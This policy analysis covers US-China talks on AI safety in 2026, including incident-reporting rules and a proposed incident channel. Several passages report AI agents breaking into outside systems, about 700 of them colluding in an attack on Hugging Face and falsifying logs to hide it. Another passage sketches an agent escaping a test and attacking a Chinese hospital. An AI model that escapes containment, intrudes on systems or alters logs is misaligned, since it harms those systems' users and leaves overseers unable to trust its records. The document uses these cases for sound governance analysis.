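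No general federal law requires an AI developer to report such an incident, and Trump has revoked Biden's order on sharing safety test results. The companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 promised to police themselves. Listed companies must tell investors about cyber incidents they judge material, and a 2022 law provides for reports from operators of critical infrastructure. But both rules are mainly about attacks on the reporting company, so they apply more clearly to a hospital that an AI agent breaks into than to the lab that lost control of the agent.

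California has the main incident-reporting requirement written for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this significantly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

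If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, its developer might take a week to trace the intrusion, as OpenAI did. If the 15-day deadline then applied, California might not hear about it for 22 days. The state may pass the report to the federal government but does not have to. In practice the company would probably call Washington much sooner, if only because it would want help, but the incident channel would depend on the company's goodwill.

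China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within one to four hours, but this requirement does not cover every failure of an AI model inside a lab.

In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. If the task force got California's law struck down before Congress passed a replacement, Washington would have even less information to share with Beijing through the channel it promised.

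### How far the president's backing goes

The strongest objection to this explanation is that American departments work for the president. Trump could tell CAISI to join the dialogue, order the Pentagon to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing and make Commerce carry out a chip deal. When a reporter asked Bessent on 20 November about his differences with Lutnick, he said they were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to IBTimes Australia. The quick suspension of the ownership rule in 2025 supports his claim, as does the chip rule that Commerce issued even though others had written it.

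But a president's backing lasts only while he stays interested. According to Caputo and Curi, Trump approved action on chip diversion three times in six months, and Lutnick had earlier visited him privately to change his mind. Trump also declined to choose between the two secretaries in public, saying "Can't say either is wrong or right" three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen.

An incident channel would have to work without the president's daily attention. Trump would need to name an office to run it, authorize its staff to call Beijing, and direct other departments to give it information. He could do this by written order, but his successor could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

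## Whether leaders' political will is enough: the dialogue of 2026

Donald Trump could quickly sign such an order, and Xi Jinping could as easily assign one Chinese office to handle contacts with the United States. Some of the obstacles to an AI agreement look political in the sense that two presidents who meet several times a year could remove them by instructing their staffs.

The events of 2026 are the best evidence for this view. The governments had held no official AI talks since Geneva in 2024. In May the presidents agreed to resume them, and by the end of September officials had held a first session and the presidents had approved an incident channel. In those months verification became little easier, China's ministries overlapped as much as before, and Congress was no friendlier to Beijing. But both presidents now wanted talks. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Scott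 Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's belief that America is ahead in AI "gives him more leeway" to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A lead can make a president more open to talks, even if it also makes him unwilling to accept a limit.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

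Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Four days after he left, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan for an AI dialogue. AI was a sensitive subject, but both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

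Before the visit, Fudan CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed judging it by whether the leaders could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and confirm it at their later meetings that year (*Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing*, 2026). Afterwards, the centre's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the visit with making the handling of AI more pragmatic. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) was more critical, noting that four months later the presidents had signed nothing on AI guardrails and the chips that Washington had licensed for China were still not shipping.

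By 21 July officials were planning a session for September. Bessent would lead the American side, but the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026), which cited a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources.

The session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Officials discussed a channel for AI concerns that day, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), and Trump and Xi approved one by the end of the week. Such speed is hard to explain without pressure from the two leaders. The speed may also explain why the text was so short.

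The next two months brought much less. He Lifeng, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke by video on 6 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Vice primer ministro chino mantiene videollamada con secretario del Tesoro* (2026), records "serious concern" about recent American restrictions and does not mention AI. On 10 November Bessent said at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both sides to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Two days later a China Daily editorial supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting high-technology exports.

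At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called in general terms for human control of AI. Bessent later announced an understanding on military decisions, but neither government has published it.

The same leaders and negotiators did better on trade. By November they had agreed on a Board of Trade to settle mutual tariff cuts and a Board of Investment to discuss market access, The Straits Times reported. The White House also said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). So political will can produce numbers, dates and permanent bodies in less than a year. Coal is an easier subject, since both sides gain from the sale and deliveries are easy to verify. Naming an office to answer a telephone is not hard either, but neither government had publicly done so by mid-November.

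### Whether the November session took place

Under the Washington agreement, the two governments were to hold another AI exchange in November. UDN reported beforehand that both sides had formally confirmed a session for 27 November. By early December, there appeared to be no public report on whether the session took place, who attended or what it produced. Neither government appears to have announced a postponement or cancellation.

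Xinhua reported the September exchange within a day, so more than a week without news is some reason to suspect a delay, though officials may have met quietly or kept their results for the presidents. On 4 December, He Lifeng praised the results of the trade consultations when he met the American consultant Ian Bremmer in Beijing. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's report of their meeting does not mention an AI session.

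American officials could argue that the Shenzhen summit kept the promise, since the White House had said only that an exchange would occur "by November". But five days after the summit, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. If that session did not happen, the governments missed their easiest commitment, to meet.

On 30 November, during the tense weeks before the next summit, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and Greer's office warned American companies that new Chinese rules exposed them to prosecution, asset seizures and exit bans. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie* reports that a former senior Trump official found it unusual that the Treasury and Commerce departments had not joined the warning. Neither department explained why, but Bessent may have wanted to protect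 his talks.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day with its own complaints, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. These included the limits on rented computing and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which the ministry said had no factual basis. Bessent's Treasury was thus imposing sanctions on Chinese AI companies while he led the AI dialogue.

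Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce was due to expire less than four weeks later, Sky News Arabia noted, so they would have to divide their attention among AI, tariffs and rare earths.

### What changed the incentives

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that an AI system could enter someone else's computers without a person ordering it to. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI was training and testing the model at the time, and reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

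The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. The research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI thought it had isolated them. About 700 of them joined the attack. VOA reported that they also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

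Neither incident involved China, but it is easy to imagine a similar one there. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking.

The timing limits how much the incidents can explain why the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi agreed in May, before either incident, to hold a dialogue, and planning for the September session was under way the day after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. The incidents probably had more influence on what the dialogue produced, because a channel for reporting runaway agents addresses the problem they exposed.

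Calls from the industry for a coordinated slowdown came later still. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of machines a thousand times smarter than themselves. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared Wang's essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

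Chinese executives have spoken publicly too. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, sees a similar consensus forming in both countries. Xiao cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who have discussed artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. In Xiao's account, neither man asked for a slowdown.

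These appeals have had less visible effect on the two governments than the incidents have. In late September the governments agreed to warn each other about accidents but set no limits on the pace of development.

### Five questions the incident channel leaves open

Describing the channel as a direct line for serious incidents leaves out much of what the people running it would need to know. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and the two would require very different conversations.

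| Question | What officials have said | What they have not said | What analysts suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one, according to Bessent | A definition or threshold | Paul Triolo: an agent enters systems without permission. Chan: serious physical or economic harm |
| Who reports it? | Either government | How a government would learn of it from a company | Triolo: both countries should require company reports |
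| Who answers? | Nothing | The office, its hours and its authority | Triolo: technical staff. Sisson: the leaders, if it affects nuclear command |
| What does the caller disclose? | Nothing beyond a warning | Which details | Chan: limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Any duty to reply, help or hold back | LaRoche: a shared understanding of how to respond |

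If the June break-in had happened at a Chinese health agency, Triolo's test would have required Washington to call, because the model entered without permission. Chan's probably would not have, because nobody was hurt and no patient's records seem to have leaked. Triolo's test would lead to more calls, many of them trivial, and give the officials practice. Chan's would reserve the line for emergencies, but the two offices might then speak for the first time during one.

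Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. A stolen model is an awkward case because if somebody stole the weights of a leading American system, Washington might well suspect China, and would then be unlikely to report the theft to Beijing.

Triolo thinks the technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The US institution would presumably be CAISI, which has no public role in the dialogue.

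### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test on a Saturday night and gets into the computer network of a hospital in Chengdu. Appointments and laboratory results disappear from the hospital's screens. The hospital's engineers trace the intruder to rented servers in three countries and see that it is deleting the traces of its activity. They alert the authorities within hours, as Chinese rules require for a serious incident.

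Beijing then has to decide who is responsible. A company may have lost control of its agent, criminals may be using an American model, or an American intelligence service may be attacking. The technical evidence might not show which, because the agents at Hugging Face worked together in large numbers and falsified logs, and investigators would normally take both as signs of human intent.

A warning from Washington would help only if Beijing had reason to believe it. Suppose, leaving criminals aside, that Chinese officials start with a 30 per cent suspicion of a deliberate attack and assume that Washington would falsely report one in ten real attacks as an accident. The table shows how their suspicion changes with how often they expect Washington to report genuine accidents in time. All the numbers are invented.

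| Genuine accidents that Washington reports in time | Suspicion of an attack after a warning | Suspicion of an attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 8% | 44% |
| 95% | 4% | 89% |

In the middle row, for example, a real accident leads to a warning in 35 per cent of all cases (0.7 × 0.5), and a disguised attack does so in 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1). The chance of an attack after a warning is therefore 3 in 38, or about 8 per cent.

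If Washington seldom learns of accidents in time, the channel is useless, because Beijing knows no more after a warning than before it. A dependable channel is much better, but it creates a danger, because Chinese officials who expect a call after every accident will read silence as a sign of attack. If the company in the Chengdu case took a week to trace its agent, as OpenAI did in July, Washington would be silent for an innocent reason, but Beijing would be 89 per cent sure that it was under attack.

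The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that either side may ask questions as well as report incidents. A Chinese duty officer would call and describe the intrusion, and an American counterpart would reply that Washington had ordered no such operation and was checking with the AI companies. Beijing might doubt the denial, but it would have a reason to wait. Bessent's published description covers a government reporting on its own models, but it does not mention a right to ask questions or a deadline for answering them.

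Once the company had found its agent, even a short notice should include the internet addresses the agent was using, so that the hospital could block them at once. Washington should also separate what it had checked from what it had taken from the company's logs, which the agent might have altered. Otherwise an honest official could pass on false information that Beijing would later take for a lie.

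The two governments could also promise to wait, say, 48 hours after a warning before retaliating. This promise might be worth more to both than a detailed technical report, although a government under a real attack would not keep it for long.

Presidents cannot do this work themselves, but they can make it possible by appointing the officers and telling them what they may say. Both governments would have to free these officers from the approvals that have left American military calls to China unanswered. Nothing in the list requires either country to slow its labs or give up any chips. This part of the case for political will is convincing, because leaders who wanted a working channel could have one within months.

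### How far analysts expect the dialogue to go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the US–China relationship allows for much more than the September results. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Neither man opposes the talks. McGuire sees them as a confidence-building measure, and Chan has suggested that cooperation could start with small technical exchanges.

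The hopeful forecasts were modest too. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Other experts told VOA that the next meeting could succeed without a sweeping agreement if the two sides compared recent incidents and safety practices. LaRoche said a hotline could be "a step in the right direction". Optimists and sceptics thus disagree less about what will happen next than about whether it will lead to further progress.

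Xiao calls dialogue a strategic necessity but does not expect it to end the rivalry. Its aims are to manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis. Xiao also wanted the governments to move quickly and with clear goals, and so far they have been better at moving quickly than at defining their goals.

Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He added that an idea now adopted as American policy stands in the way. Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but that would not oblige any developer to use them.

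Events since September mostly support McGuire's view. The Shenzhen meeting produced nothing new in writing on AI, and it is unclear what happened to the November session. The understanding on military decisions may go beyond what he expected, but only if Beijing accepts Bessent's account of it. By Fudan's test, the leaders had still not got far beyond a procedural breakthrough after three meetings.

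However, three months is a short trial, and McGuire's claim is about what the relationship allows rather than what busy officials had time to finish. The Miami meeting could help show which of these limited the results. If the presidents publish a definition of a serious incident and name the offices that will respond, they will have gone further than the September results without a concession on chips. Another promise of guardrails with no text would suggest that the limit McGuire described is real, or that neither president has tried very hard to exceed it.

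## Which obstacle stopped what: three official attempts compared

The United States and China made three attempts in two and a half years, at Geneva, at Lima and in the 2026 talks, and got three different results. Comparing them can help show whether the relationship between the two countries ruled out more in 2026, as Chris McGuire thinks, or whether the presidents hardly tried. The 2026 talks alone are not enough to tell.

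| | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 | 2026 dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of negotiators | White House senior director and acting State Department envoy; Chinese department head | Presidents, after more than a year of staff work | Treasury secretary and vice premier, with the presidents' approval |
| Lead agencies | National Security Council and State Department; Foreign Ministry | National Security Council; China's lead agency not public | Treasury; Chinese trade team |
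| Cost to the United States | None | Almost none, since it already had the policy | Some disclosure, if it uses the channel |
| Cost to China | None | A possible opening to talks on its arsenal | Some disclosure, if it uses the channel |
| Need for verification | None | High in principle; no checks agreed | Low for the channel, high for the military understanding |
| Need for Congress | None | None | None for the channel; perhaps some for a binding military promise |
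| Wider relations | Recovering, with new American tariffs the same day | Nuclear talks suspended; Joe Biden about to leave office | Trade truce and three summits, with new chip rules days before the third |
| Result | Two readouts, no date for another meeting | One sentence that both governments published | Dialogue and channel in writing; military understanding unwritten |

### What changed between the attempts

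The two governments did not come to trust each other in the six months between Geneva and Lima. China's ministries kept their overlapping powers, Congress stayed hostile, and *anquan* still meant both safety and security. These unchanged obstacles cannot on their own explain why Lima produced a text and Geneva did not. Relations had not improved much either. Biden announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars on the day the delegations met in Geneva, and by November Beijing had suspended the nuclear arms talks.

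The subject became much narrower between attempts, and the rank of the people agreeing to it and the amount of preparation also changed. Because all three changed together, comparing the attempts cannot separate their effects. An obstacle present in all three attempts may also have mattered more for one subject than for another. For example, distrust could block a promise about chips without affecting one about who decides to launch a nuclear weapon.

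The 2026 results can be compared more closely because the leaders did not change, although new American chip rules strained relations just before Shenzhen. The governments announced an incident channel in writing but did not define an incident. Two months later, by Scott Bessent's account, the presidents reached a more ambitious understanding but put nothing in writing. Unfinished staff work could explain both the missing definition and the missing text, but so could a wish to avoid binding commitments.

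Three cases are too few to isolate a cause. If each of the eight proposed obstacles is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, but only three attempts to compare. The attempts also influenced one another, since the Americans who prepared Lima had seen Geneva fail. And the comparison leaves out every proposal that officials dropped before it reached a meeting.

### What each explanation would have predicted

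Three cases can still embarrass an explanation, if it predicted something that did not happen.

| Explanation | What it would have predicted | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing ground | Agreement only where neither side has to slow down | Lima; no cap in any attempt | The channel has no definition, though a definition slows nobody |
| Distrust | Precise terms, so that each side can prove a breach | No cap | Both sides accepted vague terms in Lima and in 2026 |
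| Verification | Talks that reach a limit and fail over inspections | No cap | No known attempt got as far as inspections |
| Different meanings of safety | Failure on loss of control, success on weapons and crime | Geneva's argument over runaway AI | No commitment on biological weapons |
| Negotiating habits | Results only after long preparation | Geneva and Lima | A channel within about four months in 2026 |
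| Divided authority | Principles from leaders, then missing details | The unstaffed channel | It cannot explain why Beijing and Washington sought no cap |
| Congress | Less agreement when Congress is more hostile | No cap | More agreement in 2026 than at Geneva |
| Lack of political will | Results once both presidents want them | May to September 2026 | Shenzhen, where both presidents called for safeguards and published none |

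Another problem with the explanation based on different meanings is that both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI summit in Britain in November 2023, six months before Geneva. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which collects statements from both countries, quotes the declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China had therefore already endorsed the concern that its delegation reportedly dismissed as academic. Either the delegation had different instructions or the signature had committed China to very little.

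Lack of will is the hardest explanation to disprove, because one can explain any result afterward by saying that the leaders did or did not want the talks to succeed. To explain a result, it needs evidence of what the leaders wanted that does not come from the result itself.

### What studies of the common ground add

Because there are few cases to study, researchers have turned to comparing documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company texts, 30 of them Chinese, in their original languages. It sorts 430 passages by the risk or kind of rule each discusses, then grades how far the two countries agree. Overlap is "strong" if most of the material shows the same understanding, "moderate" if there are also key differences, and "weak" if most of it shows different understandings.

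The team found that the countries overlapped strongly on two of eight risks, unreliable systems and systems whose workings are hidden from users. Overlap was weak on privacy and moderate on the other five, including dangerous capabilities. The countries agreed less on what to do. They overlapped strongly on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together, but weakly on information disclosure and on controlling inputs such as computing power. The governments were therefore furthest apart on the kinds of rule that a substantive agreement would need, since an incident channel depends on disclosure and a training cap depends on input controls.

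The study also shows how a shared worry can lead to different tests. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much easier models make building a weapon than the internet already does. Laboratories in the two countries could exchange results on chemical risks and find they had measured different things.

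These grades are rough. Two authors graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they disagreed. They collected the documents in April 2024, and the American side relies heavily on Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that common ground is not necessarily where talks would be most valuable.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the dangers of cooperating. It considers four areas of work and four ways cooperation in each could backfire.

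| Area | Makes AI in general more powerful | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely in most cases | Mostly avoidable | Possible, about chips and data centres | It could hide a flaw in the checks |
| Shared protocols and definitions | Very unlikely | Hardly | Little, unless very detailed | Not directly, but it may bend standards its own way |
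| Shared computing and software | Possible | Somewhat | Depends on the system | It could misuse or tamper with them |
| Tests of models | Only indirectly | Possible, through tricks that bring out a model's best performance | Possible for hacking, little for bias | Little from shared questions, more from joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues judged the first two areas less challenging than the others. They give a common definition of an AI incident as an example of a useful protocol, and the 2026 channel lacks one. Bessent has spoken of exchanging testing methods, which belongs to a harder area. If the governments had set the agenda out of fear of giving things away, they would probably have settled the definition first. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that protocols can become more political than research, because they turn knowledge into rules.

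They based their assessment on their own judgement rather than on interviews with negotiators, and they did not weigh the benefits of each area. Siddiqui worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

Kimmel surveyed former participants in official dialogues, who were much more pessimistic. But one of the two topics they favoured, using AI to repair open-source software, fits an area where the document study found strong overlap. Both American and Chinese texts discuss using AI to defend computer systems. Since two such different methods support the same kind of work, it is probably a good candidate for an early joint project.

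### Wish or means

After the September talks, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, claimed that both sides were willing and that the question was how to proceed. According to the version in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been very short, so the two governments would discuss specifics in November. The account wanted them to decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report. That list is more demanding than anything Washington has published, and it fits poorly with the view that China always wants to agree on principles first.

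Bessent described a similar order of work. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he told CNBC the governments would set up the "incident line" and then discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers. Officials expected to meet in Shenzhen for these discussions. The presidents met there on schedule, but neither government had published a protocol by early December. Lack of time, a reasonable excuse in September, was less convincing ten weeks later.

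Both governments can write precise rules on AI when they want to. Washington's November rule on rented chips has a numerical threshold and a 90-day deadline. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that have hacking abilities and were trained on sensitive data, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Officials in both capitals have at least some of the skill an agreement needs, but they have used it to restrict foreigners' access to chips and AI tools.

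The evidence suggests that Washington does not want a cap. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said AI labs "can slow down anytime they want to", which leaves the decision to the companies. Washington also has a valuable concession to offer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The November rule threatens that supply. If Washington badly wanted a Chinese commitment on AI safety, it could offer to relax the rule in return, but it has not publicly done so.

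A lack of means is still a plausible obstacle to the incident channel, because somebody has to staff it and write the procedures. This explanation becomes less plausible with each month that neither president assigns anyone the job.

### Whether better verification would change the decision

Suppose a device could measure every large training run without exposing anything else. It would make a cap possible if each government privately prefers mutual restraint to a race and is holding back from an agreement only because the other might cheat. But it would make no difference if Washington prefers to race while it is ahead.

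Nuclear testing offers some evidence for both views. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit such work with helping to advance arms control. Better measurement helped bring the treaty into force, but both governments had already wanted a limit in 1974 and had said they would respect it before the treaty took effect. Relations had also greatly improved by 1988, which may partly explain why the experiment happened.

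None of the three AI attempts tested whether compliance could be verified. The Geneva talks set no limit to check. In Lima, the presidents accepted a promise that neither could verify, probably because neither wanted to break it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen agreement.

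The best counterargument is that officials never propose a cap because they know they could not verify compliance. If so, governments that wanted a cap should at least be interested in joint research on verification, which is inexpensive and commits nobody to a limit. No published account of the 2026 talks appears to mention such research. This is only weak evidence of indifference, since the talks are at an early stage, but if the two sides began such research, the case that verification is the real obstacle would be much stronger.

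### The negotiator's rank and the agency behind him

The higher-level talks produced more. Officials below ministerial level produced nothing in Geneva, while presidents agreed on one sentence in Lima, and a vice premier and a Treasury secretary set up a channel. But high rank may be as much a sign that a deal is ready as a cause of it, because presidents usually approve what their staffs have nearly finished.

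The Shenzhen meeting is the clearest case against relying on the participants' rank. The two countries' top leaders met there, but the result was less definite than Lima's. The Lima meeting also had the support of an office that had worked on a single question for more than a year. In Shenzhen, no agency with authority over either country's armed forces had a public role in the AI dialogue.

Trump told Xi Jinping there that they would "never have a problem" while they were both in charge. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the new chip curbs, were sitting beside him. Beijing seems to have decided to rely on the president anyway. The following week, it extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals, and a Chinese airline subsidiary agreed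 to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Hindustan Times that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

Good relations between top leaders therefore helped with minerals and aircraft, where ministries and companies were ready to carry out a decision, but have done less for AI. Senior officials are probably more important for approving a commitment, and the responsible agency for making it usable, so a limit on AI would need both.

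Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, has suggested bypassing the federal agencies. He told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that California could go first. The state already has a law on reporting AI incidents, and in 2013 it signed a climate memorandum with China's planning commission. But the Constitution bars a state from making a binding agreement with a foreign power unless Congress consents, and California cannot make commitments on behalf of American intelligence agencies or the armed forces.

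### Whether small agreements grow

Hopes for the dialogue depend largely on small steps leading to bigger ones. The Shenzhen promise appears broader than the Lima one, since Bessent described it as covering a wider range of military operations, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. It is also less firm, because Beijing has not confirmed it.

The Bletchley summit did not lead to much further agreement either. At the follow-up summit in Seoul, a week after the Geneva talks, China did not join the governments' joint statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges. The US and Chinese militaries have had more success with their 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times reported that they were still meeting to discuss the rules in November 2026, when they chose topics for the following year. The rules have lasted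 through several crises but have not led to limits on weapons.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow can hardly have been the main cause of the partial nuclear test ban that followed, though supporters of small steps often cite the Cold War. The two governments agreed on the hotline in June and the test ban in August, but they had been negotiating about a test ban since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened them into wanting both agreements.

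Nothing on the public record suggests that a US–China limit on AI was within reach, which weakens sceptics' worry that small agreements replace larger ones. A president who can announce a dialogue is under less pressure to deliver a limit, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI at least four times since 2023, giving their leaders something to announce each time.

Whether a small agreement grows may depend on the record it produces. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without notifications, the governments would have no record of cases and so could not learn how the risks develop. A meeting produces a readout, and the Lima statement provided a sentence to quote. A working incident channel would produce a list of accidents that both governments had seen, including some that neither had expected when they decided what to report.
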